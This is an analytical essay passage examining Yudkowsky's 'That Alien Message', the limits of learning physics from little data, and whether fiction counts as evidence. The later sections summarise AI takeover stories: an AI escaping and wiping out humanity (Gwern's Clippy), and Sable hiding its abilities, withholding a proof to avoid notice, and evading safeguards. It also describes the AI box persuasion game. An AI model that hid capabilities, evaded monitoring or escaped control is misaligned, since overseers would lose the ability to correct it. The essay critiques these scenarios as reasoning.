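where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre this comes to 0.7 nanometres, about three million times smaller than one of the webcam's pixels. A sharper camera wouldn't help much either. The machine has to work out the strength of gravity from the same fall, and a slightly different value would absorb the correction. Astronomers found the first evidence for Einstein's theory in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

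Grass is no better, because how a blade bends depends on its weight and stiffness, which the machine isn't given. In his essay, titotal had shown pictures of an apple and some grass, and invited readers to think about how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. He then admitted that both were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so the pictures held no evidence for general relativity.

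### Could it have considered the theory anyway?

Defenders of the claim can point out that a real picture contains more than an apple, perhaps a shadow, a tree bending in the wind, or the Moon through a window. titotal conceded that astronomical data in the background would change matters. A physics textbook in the background would change them even more, but the machine would then be learning from the textbook rather than from the apple, as the claim requires.

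They can also point out that every pixel has some connection with the deepest laws of physics. An apple is red because of its chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics, and the sunlight falling on it comes from a star that gravity holds together. One suggestion was to use chromatic aberration, the slight colour fringes that appear because a lens bends different colours by different amounts. This is the best form of the argument, since Solomonoff induction could exploit even the faintest correlation.

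But the machine would first have to know how the physical world turns into pixels. A webcam reduces the whole spectrum of light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and many different spectra give the same three. A lens, a sensor and usually a compression program also alter the picture. The machine has to work out all of these effects from the same pixels. It could attribute a red fringe to the way light bends, a badly aligned red sensor or an artist's choice. titotal had skipped most of this difficulty by assuming that the machine could see the picture.

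The last defence is that considering a theory isn't the same as confirming it. Yudkowsky did say that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis, so titotal's demand for a decent probability is stricter than the original claim. But "consideration" is vague here. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before any observation, so in that sense the claim is true even with no frames. If general relativity takes 100 bits more to write down than a constant downward pull, it starts with about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of that simpler theory, and an enormous number of other theories could rank ahead of it.

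A more interesting reading is that a clever mind would pick out general relativity early as a theory worth having. titotal's list of rival explanations gives this some support, because one of them, the accelerating spaceship, is close to Einstein's starting point. Einstein realised that someone shut in a lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. A superintelligence that noticed this, and already had the geometry of curved spaces, might well go on to Einstein's equations out of curiosity. Yudkowsky observed that Bernhard Riemann had invented that geometry before Einstein had a use for it. But on this reading nearly all the work is mathematics, with only one number coming from the apple.

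So it is defensible to claim that a superintelligence could think of general relativity after seeing very little, but wrong to claim that three frames would give it much reason to believe the theory. The difference matters because a mind that wants to build something has to know which of its theories is true. The humans in Yudkowsky's story have the same problem, since after thousands of years of frames they still don't fully know the aliens' physics. They learn a great deal more once they can read about the aliens' experiments, and experiments are the kind of work that fast thinking speeds up least.

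### A strange file, solved in two days

In 2022, some readers of the forum LessWrong were arguing about whether anyone could decode such a message without infinite computing power, and one of them set up a contest to find out. He posted a file of 134,080 bits, about a thirtieth the size of a frame in the story, with a tale about a friend at NASA who wanted help. Readers had two weeks to find the process that generated the file, and they could work together.

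The readers took two days. One noticed that every block of 64 bits could be read as a number in the standard format computers use for decimals, which turned the file into a list starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Some later numbers are half of an earlier one (0.65 is half of 1.3), and others come in pairs that differ only in sign (−1.15 and 1.15). Another reader used these clues to find the rule. The generator moves along its own list, looking at the next two numbers. If both are smaller than two, ignoring any minus sign, it multiplies them, adds one and appends the result to the list, followed by the two numbers' difference, subtracted in each order. Otherwise it appends half of the first number. This rule produces all 2,095 numbers from the first three, and the winner's short program reproduced the file exactly.

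The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence, but thought he had made the puzzle too easy. The file contained everything the process had produced, whereas a scientist usually sees only a small part of a much larger system. It also used a human-designed format that many of the readers used every day. This disappointed one sceptic, who had argued that unfamiliar formats were the real obstacle. He had a point, because the same gap between the world and the pixels makes the apple so difficult. The readers also knew that a short program existed, which the people in Yudkowsky's story don't know. Some of those people doubt at first that the flickering is a message at all.

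In a follow-up, *Challenge*, the program to find was about as short as the first one but took nearly ten minutes to run. A person with one similar computer could test about 144 such guesses a day. Solomonoff induction ignores this limit because it counts a program's length and not its running time.

The most realistic part of the story's decoding is probably the discovery that the bits form a picture. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a general method that looks for order in a string of bits to find the number and size of its dimensions. Its example is the 1,679-bit message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974. The message's designers made decoding easier by choosing a length that is the product of two prime numbers, 23 and 73, so that the bits would fill only one shape of rectangle. Yudkowsky's humans get no such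 help, but their pictures are much bigger and have far more pattern in them.

### Physics without the answers

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that is in effect a much easier version of the apple problem. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he wanted to give a machine everything that people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. The machine would have special relativity, Riemann's geometry and decades of measurements of Mercury's orbit. A machine that passed would still be a long way from solving the problem with only three frames of an apple, but one that can't pass this test can't solve the apple problem either.

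Nothing has come close so far. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in the journal *Nature*, describes several attempts, including one by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then told it about experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time and about Einstein's lift thought experiment. When he asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it. Mostly it imitated the prose of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

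We can't fairly conclude much about superintelligence from this, because the model is weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that its basic version scored 23.9 per cent on a standard set of harder school science questions. Most of these offer four answers, so it did about as well as someone guessing. Hla writes that the basic training for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, used 22 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about 130 years to read without stopping. The model learned very little from all this text, unlike the mind Yudkowsky imagined, which learns a great deal from very little data.

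A better model would raise the opposite worry, that it had already seen the answer. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. They tried to filter out anything later, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can slip in through modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library records. The model can't be used for Hassabis's test in any case, because physicists had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years before its cutoff. After seeing some examples, it did solve a few very simple programming problems, although its training texts predate digital computers. In one case it decoded a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus, a small but real step beyond those texts.

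*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can raise a model's score. Researchers gave a language model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an invisible ether, and asked which was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when it could recognise the episodes, but only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were disguised. Even then it got relativity right every time, probably because it recognised the formula. The model was fairly small and the test covered only five episodes, two of them invented, so a stronger model might do better. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any claim that a machine has rediscovered relativity if it had already read about it.

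The closest experiment to the falling apple used planets. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. It learned something about the orbits, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each solar system. The model had much better data on gravity than a webcam could provide, so it didn't fail for lack of information. Its training apparently didn't push it to look for one law that covered everything, which is what Newton wanted.

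Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the difficulty is more basic. He divides reasoning into deduction (working out what follows from a rule), induction (finding a rule that fits many cases) and abduction (inventing an explanation). He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with those assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Einstein had almost no bad predictions to correct. Newton's theory worked extremely well, and astronomers had explained Mercury's odd orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a machine trained to reduce its errors would have done the same.

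Yudkowsky and Zahavy both think that Einstein's theory needed very little new data. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how much a better mind could do, and Zahavy as a sign of what language models are missing. They could both be right. But it is risky to call machines "structurally incapable" when they are changing so quickly. In May 2026 an AI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan considered the result a real conceptual advance, though it combined ideas that were already in the literature.

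The historical tests will always suffer from leaks, so researchers have started to invent physics that no book describes. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems find simple theories there but not in our world, the theories we are still missing may be complicated or hard to test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the kind of reasoning that led from Kepler to Newton and Einstein into four steps and tests each separately. These worlds are much closer to Yudkowsky's story than old books are, since his humans also have to work out the physics of a universe they have never lived in.

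Another improvement is to let the machine ask for more evidence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI can rediscover known breakthroughs on its own. The AI can ask for an experiment, and the examiners supply a result if scientists of the period could have run it. This would test whether the AI knows what to look at next, which the webcam claim leaves out. For example, a mind that could ask for data on Mercury's orbit would need far fewer frames of the apple.

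### Other senders, other endings

An animated version of *That Alien Message* appeared in 2024 and brought the story to people who don't read forums. One viewer revived the question of patience, pointing out that the plot needs a civilisation that waits for millions of years and some explanation of why it hardly changes in that time. Alicorn, who writes fiction for much the same readers as Yudkowsky, also wrote a story about signalling stars, "Starwink", which a reader recommended on LessWrong in 2020.

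Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights", published a few weeks before Yudkowsky's story, tells a similar escape story from the makers' point of view. Daniel Cliff, a very rich man, wants an artificial mind that will put him ahead of his rivals. He evolves a population of small creatures inside an extremely fast computer, much as Sturgeon's biochemist bred his Neoterics. A scientist he tries to hire turns him down because evolution works by killing, and Cliff would be creating minds that can suffer and then discarding most of them. Cliff goes ahead anyway. The creatures become cleverer than he is and eventually leave for a universe of their own.

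Yudkowsky's aliens are too slow to notice anything, so readers never learn whether a more careful maker would have done better. In Egan's story, Cliff watches his creatures closely and interferes whenever he likes, but he still can't keep them. They want to escape him more than they want his world, which makes it easier to see that Yudkowsky's ending depends on what the prisoners want as well as on how clever they are. Egan also makes the reader feel sorry for the creatures without making them human, which Yudkowsky didn't attempt.

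In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), American scientists in the Nevada desert try and fail to decode an apparent message from the stars, carried by a stream of neutrinos (particles that pass through almost everything). Peter Hogarth, the mathematician who narrates the book, proves that the signal has a certain mathematical property, and others use a fragment of it as a recipe for a strange slime. Nobody finds out what the whole signal means, or even whether it is a message. Each expert tends to see in it what his own field has prepared him to see.

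Lem's scientists are fewer and have much less time than Yudkowsky's, but their worst disadvantage is that their signal only repeats itself. A theory that fits the first transmission will fit every repeat, whether or not it is right. Yudkowsky's physicists get a new frame every ten years, and the new data rules out one of their two leading theories within 128 bits. If the stars had only repeated the first frame, even eight million Einsteins might still disagree about what it meant.

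## Can an invented story count as evidence?

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), published seven months before *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky warned readers against learning about the future from stories. He had used the phrase in its title in a talk as early as 2003, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people usually asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argued that relying on such stories was a mistake even for people who knew they were fiction.

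One problem with using stories as evidence is that writers choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. That ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Someone who tallied the endings of a hundred films about AI would learn very little about AI, because the endings mostly reflect what audiences enjoy.

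Probability theory gives a stricter version of this point. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The release of a film in which an AI turns against its makers doesn't change the odds that real AI will do the same. Studios would make the film whether or not real AI will rebel, because films about rebellion sell tickets. The film's release is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is one.

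A novel by an expert might be slightly better evidence, since it could reveal what the expert thinks. Yudkowsky recalled a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer. Someone suggested that Vinge doubted it, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was making excuses for a fictional character. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way. Even that choice is poor evidence of what Vinge believed about brains and computers. Vinge thought that no author could portray a superhuman mind at full strength, so he had a good reason to take away Tunç's hardware whatever he believed.

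Novelists also have to pick one possibility, whereas forecasters can give probabilities for several. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody whose hero, creeping into an alien spacecraft, holds a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

Starting with one specific scenario makes it easy to overlook most of the evidence needed to support it. Yudkowsky called the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition", meaning roughly one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. It would take 98 bits of evidence to bring the odds to one to four, and only seven more to make it about 97 per cent certain. Anyone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put us in capsules is treating that scenario as worth considering without the first 98 bits of evidence.

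A familiar film then becomes the starting point for whatever people think next. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as though those were the only choices. People objected to his arguments by asking whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling events on another planet much like Earth. He didn't accuse anyone of believing the films, and he noted that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. To argue that the films influenced people anyway, he relied partly on experiments in which glimpsing a single word affected people's judgements. Psychologists have since failed to repeat many of the more dramatic results of that kind, so this part of his case is weaker than it looked in 2007.

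*That Alien Message* is mostly consistent with the essay. Yudkowsky never treated the escape as a real event, and he based his main moral, that Einstein used his evidence inefficiently, on a mathematical limit that he could have explained without the story. He had also complained that *The Matrix* makes people forget how powerful a smarter mind could be, and a different story might correct that.

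But Yudkowsky's essay also set a stricter rule, that any influence on our beliefs other than evidence makes them worse on average. The sympathy readers feel for the prisoners in his story is such an influence. Readers who start from the story will also ask whether a machine could get out before asking whether it would want to. By his own standard, the story is acceptable only where a reader could check the argument without it. That check is possible for the limit on what can be learned from data, but much less so for the escape.

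### How detail makes a story seem likelier

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy, and they found it even among professional forecasters.

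In July 1982 the two psychologists tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group's average was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with a forecast about oil, and with a forecast about floods that they gave to Canadian students:

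| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | The price of oil rises dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | 2.2% | 3.1% |

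No forecaster contradicted himself, because nobody saw both versions of the question. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the detailed version made one too high or the bare version made the other too low. The Polish government had imposed martial law the previous December, and forecasters who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland. If so, their estimate was too low and the extra detail corrected an oversight.

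Forgetting can't explain some of the other results. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students could see both options, and 58 per cent wrongly chose the second. When the second option combined the man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, only 29 per cent chose it. Much of the error came from the link between age and heart attacks, and a plot consists largely of such links.

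Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another group of students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several statements about him by likelihood. When one statement said that he had killed one of his employees, 23 per cent thought it more likely than that he was a drug addict. Among students whose version added "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50 per cent did, even though this version excludes killings for any other reason.

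Some people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", and so misunderstand the question rather than reason badly. To avoid the word, Tversky and Kahneman offered students an imaginary bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students could bet on red-green-red-red-red or on a longer sequence that added one more green. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be more likely, but 63 per cent preferred it, perhaps because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die. People can recognise the mistake when somebody explains it, however. When another group saw the correct and incorrect arguments about a similar bet side by side, 76 per cent picked the correct one.

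Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for establishing that something is feasible. But they warned that relying on them to judge probability "can be highly misleading". A story in which a fast mind escapes from a sealed computer might have five steps. The mind wants to leave, it learns how its guards think, they let it talk to them, one of them does what it suggests, and nobody notices in time. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of

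0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a reader could be right to find every step convincing, even though the whole story was twice as likely to turn out false as to come true.

It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and judge a story too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should rise. Similarly, a mind that understands its guards well is more likely to persuade them. The chance of escaping by some route is also higher than the 33 per cent chance of one particular escape, and Tversky and Kahneman noted that people tend to underrate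 outcomes that can happen in many ways.

### Does imagining something change how likely it is?

In 2015 Mark Friedenbach, who ran a reading group on Yudkowsky's collected essays, announced that he was quitting both the group and the LessWrong forum. He complained in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that the essays taught people to prefer thought experiments to real ones. One of his examples was the claim that we could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict us, to which he replied, "Were any chimps consulted?" He wanted people who worried about AI to copy asteroid researchers, who built telescopes to find orbits, sent out probes to learn what asteroids were made of, and fired projectiles to measure the damage.

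Friedenbach's rule in the replies was "Do NOT update on thought experiments", meaning that they shouldn't change how probable you think something is. He agreed that a thought experiment can make you notice that you are confused. He said you should then check whether your beliefs contradict each other and whether you have overlooked any data, and look for a test if the puzzle remains. If nobody can run one, you should act as though you don't know which theory is true. Otherwise, he warned, a clever speaker could make you believe almost anything you couldn't check for yourself.

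His critics replied that you can't choose what to test without updating. There are endless possible hypotheses, so unless you pick one at random, you must already think it more probable than most. In one critic's example, a hypothesis starts at odds of 9,999,999 to 1 against. Thinking about it brings the odds to 99 to 1 against, and an experiment then brings them to 99 to 1 in favour. The critic put the evidence at about 20 bits from the thinking and 10 from the experiment. The correct figures are nearer 17 and 13, but the thinking still provides more of the evidence.

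Another critic asked whether 3,339,799 is a prime number. Someone who has never considered it might give it a 50 per cent chance. But primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and only about one in fifteen numbers around that size is prime, so the chance falls to 7 per cent. The number ends in 9, which rules out division by 2 and 5, and its digits add up to 43, which rules out division by 3. That raises the chance to about 25 per cent. It would be silly to insist on 50 per cent after working this out, although nobody has observed anything new. Friedenbach replied that mathematics is a special case and questions about the real world need evidence from outside our heads.

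He was right that imagining an event adds no information about the world. Unless the 17 bits in the critic's example come from things the thinker already knew, the update is a mistake. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from *That Alien Message*, because it would already have considered the case of very fast prisoners and given it the right weight.

A reader who has never thought of a possibility has in effect given it no probability, and should give it some once a story brings it to mind. How much is harder to say, because the story leaves out other neglected possibilities, including some that would make the world safer. The reader should therefore become less confident in the possibilities they had already considered, but shouldn't give all the probability those lose to the one in the story.

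Both sides cited Einstein. One critic argued that his thought experiments must have been fairly reliable, because nobody finds relativity by luck. Friedenbach replied that observations, not the thought experiments, proved Einstein right. A trained physicist in the discussion added that after finishing general relativity, Einstein followed his intuition into one dead end after another and made no further significant contributions. That last claim is too harsh, because in 1935 Einstein and two colleagues published a thought experiment about pairs of distant particles that physicists still discuss. Einstein thought it showed that quantum mechanics was incomplete. In 1964 John Bell worked out how to test the kind of theory Einstein hoped for, and experiments have since produced evidence against it. The thought experiment was one of the most fruitful in physics, but it would have misled anyone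 who took it as evidence for Einstein's view.

Some of Friedenbach's critics accepted part of his complaint. One recalled in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that Richard Feynman, after giving a beautiful argument about the conservation of energy, warned his students that nature doesn't have to match our reasoning and that they should always check. The critic thought clever arguments changed people's minds too readily on the forum.

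The two sides also disagreed about the AI box experiments, which Yudkowsky invented. One person plays an AI and tries to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. Some gatekeepers have given in. Friedenbach thought the game proved nothing, because it was nothing like a real laboratory and its rules favoured the AI. A defender called it an existence proof, aimed at people who claimed that no amount of persuasive skill would be enough. That was a fair point, since one success refutes the claim. But the players have kept the transcripts secret, and another participant complained that the gatekeeper must keep paying attention, when a real one could walk away. The game therefore gives little idea of how often a real gatekeeper would give in.

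### What a story adds to an argument

Philosophers had already been debating much the same question. In the 1990s John Norton argued that thought experiments are really arguments. They suppose an imaginary situation and include details that don't matter to the conclusion. If you remove those details, you are left with premises and reasoning, and the thought experiment is exactly as good as they are. Norton denied that imagination is a separate source of knowledge, so on his view *That Alien Message* could be persuasive and still contain a bad argument.

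The usual test case comes from Galileo. Aristotle's followers believed that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo supposed that a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at four, and asked what would happen if someone tied them together. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than eight, which is impossible. Norton would say that this is a short argument by contradiction, and that its conclusion doesn't depend on the story about the stones.

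Tamar Gendler disagreed in 1998. She pointed out that a stubborn Aristotelian could escape the bare argument, for example by claiming that two stones on a string have no single speed of falling because they aren't really one body. This is logically possible, but anyone who pictures the stones can see that it is hopeless, since how they fall surely doesn't depend on how tightly they are tied. Gendler concluded that the imagined scene draws on knowledge that people have but couldn't have put into words, and that it can justify a new belief where the argument alone would leave a way out.

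Gendler seems right about Galileo, but her defence is less helpful for stories about fast minds. People who picture the falling stones can draw on a lifetime of dropping things, but nobody has experience of a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours. Readers of these stories must therefore rely on what they know about people, which helps them fairly well to imagine what a patient prisoner might say to a bored guard, but much less to work out what a machine would want.

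Catherine Elgin gave a different account, in which fiction resembles a paint shop's colour card. A card has a size, a weight and a price, but a customer uses it as a sample of a particular shade of blue. Elgin calls this exemplification. In the same way, *Flowers for Algernon* exemplifies how a person can fail to notice what he is missing, and a reader who has seen this in Charlie may recognise it in real people. But the reader still has to look at the world to find out whether it contains what the story exemplifies, just as a customer can't learn from the card whether any house is that colour.

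In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that fiction can provide insight even though it provides little evidence. He mainly meant hypotheses that readers hadn't considered and that deserve more than a negligible probability. This kind of insight is useful only to minds with limited computing power, because a reasoner who knew all the consequences of its beliefs would already have considered every such hypothesis. His examples came from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which he said had greatly influenced his life.

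The 2015 discussion included an example of how this might work with *That Alien Message*. A reader starts out thinking that an AI is very unlikely to escape, because its makers would watch it closely and keep an off switch within reach. In the story, the reader encounters one specific kind of AI, a large group of clever people running very fast. The reader considers what such people could do with a narrow channel to the outside and decides to be more cautious until there is real information. This seems a reasonable use of a story, and it fits Wei Dai's description well.

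Wei Dai asked how readers could learn to tell insights from distractions, but didn't have an answer. One commenter had found *Nineteen Eighty-Four* an "amazingly useful new perspective" and later decided that the book had mostly made them paranoid. Another had learned what an efficient pursuer of goals would be like from the T-1000, the killer robot in *Terminator 2*, but added that a really efficient T-1000 would have killed its target at the first clear view, ending the film. This commenter had taken a sound idea from the series Yudkowsky complained about, but only by ignoring the plot. A third commenter thought that in a sane world people would get such ideas from direct, serious analysis of what could happen rather than from a search for an entertaining plot.

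### Changing one detail at a time

Dennett "turns the knobs" on a thought experiment, varying its details to see whether the intuition changes, which helps to separate an insight from the plot around it. He learned the phrase from Hofstadter, who found five knobs on Searle's Chinese Room in *The Mind's I* (1981), which they edited together. One was how fast the man in the room works, and changing that alone can change an intuition about minds. A man who takes years to produce one sentence doesn't seem to understand Chinese, but it is harder to be sure about a system that replies as fast as a native speaker.

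*That Alien Message* has at least three details that can be changed to test its conclusion that the prisoners escape before their alien makers notice. The escape takes three days by the aliens' clock.

The story's conclusion weakens gradually as the prisoners' speed falls, with no particular cutoff. At the story's own speed, they get half a billion years in those three days. If they thought only a million times faster than their makers, they would have about 8,200 years, which is longer than recorded history, and the escape would still be easy to believe. At a hundred times faster, they would have 300 days. A determined team might learn a good deal of the aliens' language in that time, but it would be extraordinary if they also learned the physics and got out unnoticed. At equal speed, they would have only the three days.

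Changing the number of people makes little difference at first. For most of the half billion years only nine people are awake at once, so one person who never aged or lost interest could do a ninth of the work, which is still a vast amount. At a hundred times human speed, the number matters much more. Eight million potential Einsteins working for 300 days would do more than six million years of work, although many would have to wait for each other's results.

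Changing the prisoners' goals alters the story most abruptly. If they like their universe and trust the aliens to look after it, they decode the pictures, learn the language and write back. The story becomes a pleasant one about pen friends, however fast the prisoners think and however many of them are geniuses. Forward had already published something like this version in *Dragon's Egg*, where the cheela overtake their human visitors and leave them a library as a present.

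Speed makes the escape believable, and numbers can partly replace speed, but the prisoners won't escape unless they want to. The story gives the least support for that desire, though it is the detail that matters most. Yudkowsky could reply that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much afterwards. That is a serious argument, but readers have to judge it separately from the plot.

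### From possible to likely

One sound story is enough to support a claim that something could happen, which is useful when somebody has said that it couldn't. Even a participant who shared Friedenbach's distrust of clever reasoning made something close to an exception for this case. A plausible plan for doing something "impossible" should make you ask why you thought it was impossible. You may find that you were wrong, but the plan may also depend on a hidden false assumption, which people tend to forget to look for.

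Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple depends on a false assumption of this kind, since three frames of video don't contain the evidence it needs. The escape in *That Alien Message* is better supported, because people have often deceived careless guards. The story shows that fast, clever and determined prisoners could escape from makers as careless as the ones it describes.

A claim about probability needs much more support than a story can give. In the five-step escape, each step had an 80 per cent chance, so the chance of all five happening was 33 per cent. Another reader might put the chance that the mind wants to leave at 5 per cent and keep the other steps the same, which lowers the total to 2 per cent. Both readers could accept the same plot. To find out who is closer to the truth, they would have to study how real systems behave or find a good general argument about what machines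 will want.

A reader of one of Yudkowsky's later parables compared two short stories. In one, a person prays and then wins the lottery. In the other, a person fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. Both are possible, but only the second seems a fair guide to what usually happens. We know that because we have met people who pray, buy lottery tickets or take classes. Nobody has yet met a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, so we have no such experience to draw on when judging a story about one.

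## Do stories of AI takeover support the argument or only illustrate it?

Scenario stories are about minds that nobody has met, but many people read them as forecasts because they are set a few months or years from now, in companies much like real ones. Three come up especially often in arguments about whether an AI could take over the world: a short story by Gwern Branwen, the story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and *AI 2027*. Their writers make quite different claims about them.

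### A takeover in a month

Gwern (2022) wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to help readers imagine a very rapid takeover by an AI built only from known techniques. A tired researcher at MoogleBook starts an experiment and goes out for the evening. By three in the morning the resulting model, HQU, has worked out that it exists in the world and that people are training it. Its training texts include a story about Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips, and HQU notices how closely the story matches its own situation. It estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is Clippy. But the reward for taking over the world would be so large that even this chance affects its choices, and each Clippy-like choice makes it more confident that it is Clippy. It escapes, spreads across the world's computers and wipes out humanity within about a month.

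HQU treats a piece of fiction as evidence about itself, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warned people about. The joke is a good one, and much of the plot depends on it. But HQU tries to take over because it had read about an AI that did, so the story's explanation of why an AI would do this is rather specific to HQU.

Gwern conveys speed mostly through his section headings, which run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". The last three have no text under them because no people are left in the story by then.

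At one point in Gwern's story, the escaped AI, Clippy, learns at a billion seconds per second, which Gwern converts to 31.7 years a second, or 114,077 years an hour. The conversion is correct, but the total comes from about a billion machines, each getting through roughly one second of experience per second. No single mind lives through 114,000 years, and combining what the machines have learned takes several hours each time, so Clippy at this stage is closer to a collective superintelligence than to a speed superintelligence. When a version a thousand times larger appears, Gwern calls it something like "7× smarter", because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Nobody knows what being seven times smarter would involve.

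In the best scene, people lose despite being careful. A national laboratory has a much larger AI of its own, LevAIthan, and keeps it safe by making it reason in steps that people can read and check. The checking takes so long that LevAIthan's warning reaches the managers much later the same day, and they decide to run the whole process again in case it was a false alarm. Gwern mentions Amdahl's law in this scene.

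An annotated version of the story links its events to technical papers. One reader complained that some of these papers didn't explain the events they were linked to, and asked why slightly less advanced models hadn't already taken over if a single lucky run could do it. The story's answer is that HQU was lucky, which is enough for fiction. Technical papers can support the individual steps, but that doesn't establish how likely all of them are to happen in one month. Gwern said only that his story might help people imagine this happening.

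### Sable's night of mathematics

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems. While working, Sable develops ways of thinking that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise, and it decides to hide what it can do. Copies of it later escape, gather money and human helpers, and cause a pandemic. Humanity hands over more and more computing power in the hope of finding cures. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and they die.

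One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Sable could prove it but chooses not to, because a proof would attract attention. This is an ingenious way around the old difficulty of portraying a mind cleverer than the author. Yudkowsky and Soares can show that Sable is capable of a superhuman proof without having to supply one, and withholding it makes the character seem shrewder.

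The book also gives a figure for how much Sable thinks. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own video version quotes the passage. Sable thinks in vectors (long lists of numbers), producing a hundred a second on each of 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to match this. The book rounds the total down to a trillion vectors. Without rounding, the result is about sixteen thousand years.

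But 200 words a minute is a little over three words a second, so each processor runs only thirty times faster than the person. In sixteen hours it gets through thirty waking days of thought. The fourteen thousand years are therefore equivalent to 200,000 people working for a month, which is a short time to spend on the Riemann hypothesis. A fictional discovery turns this crowd into one formidable mind: a "parallel scaling law" by which Sable gets better the more machines it runs on, with all of them sharing memories.

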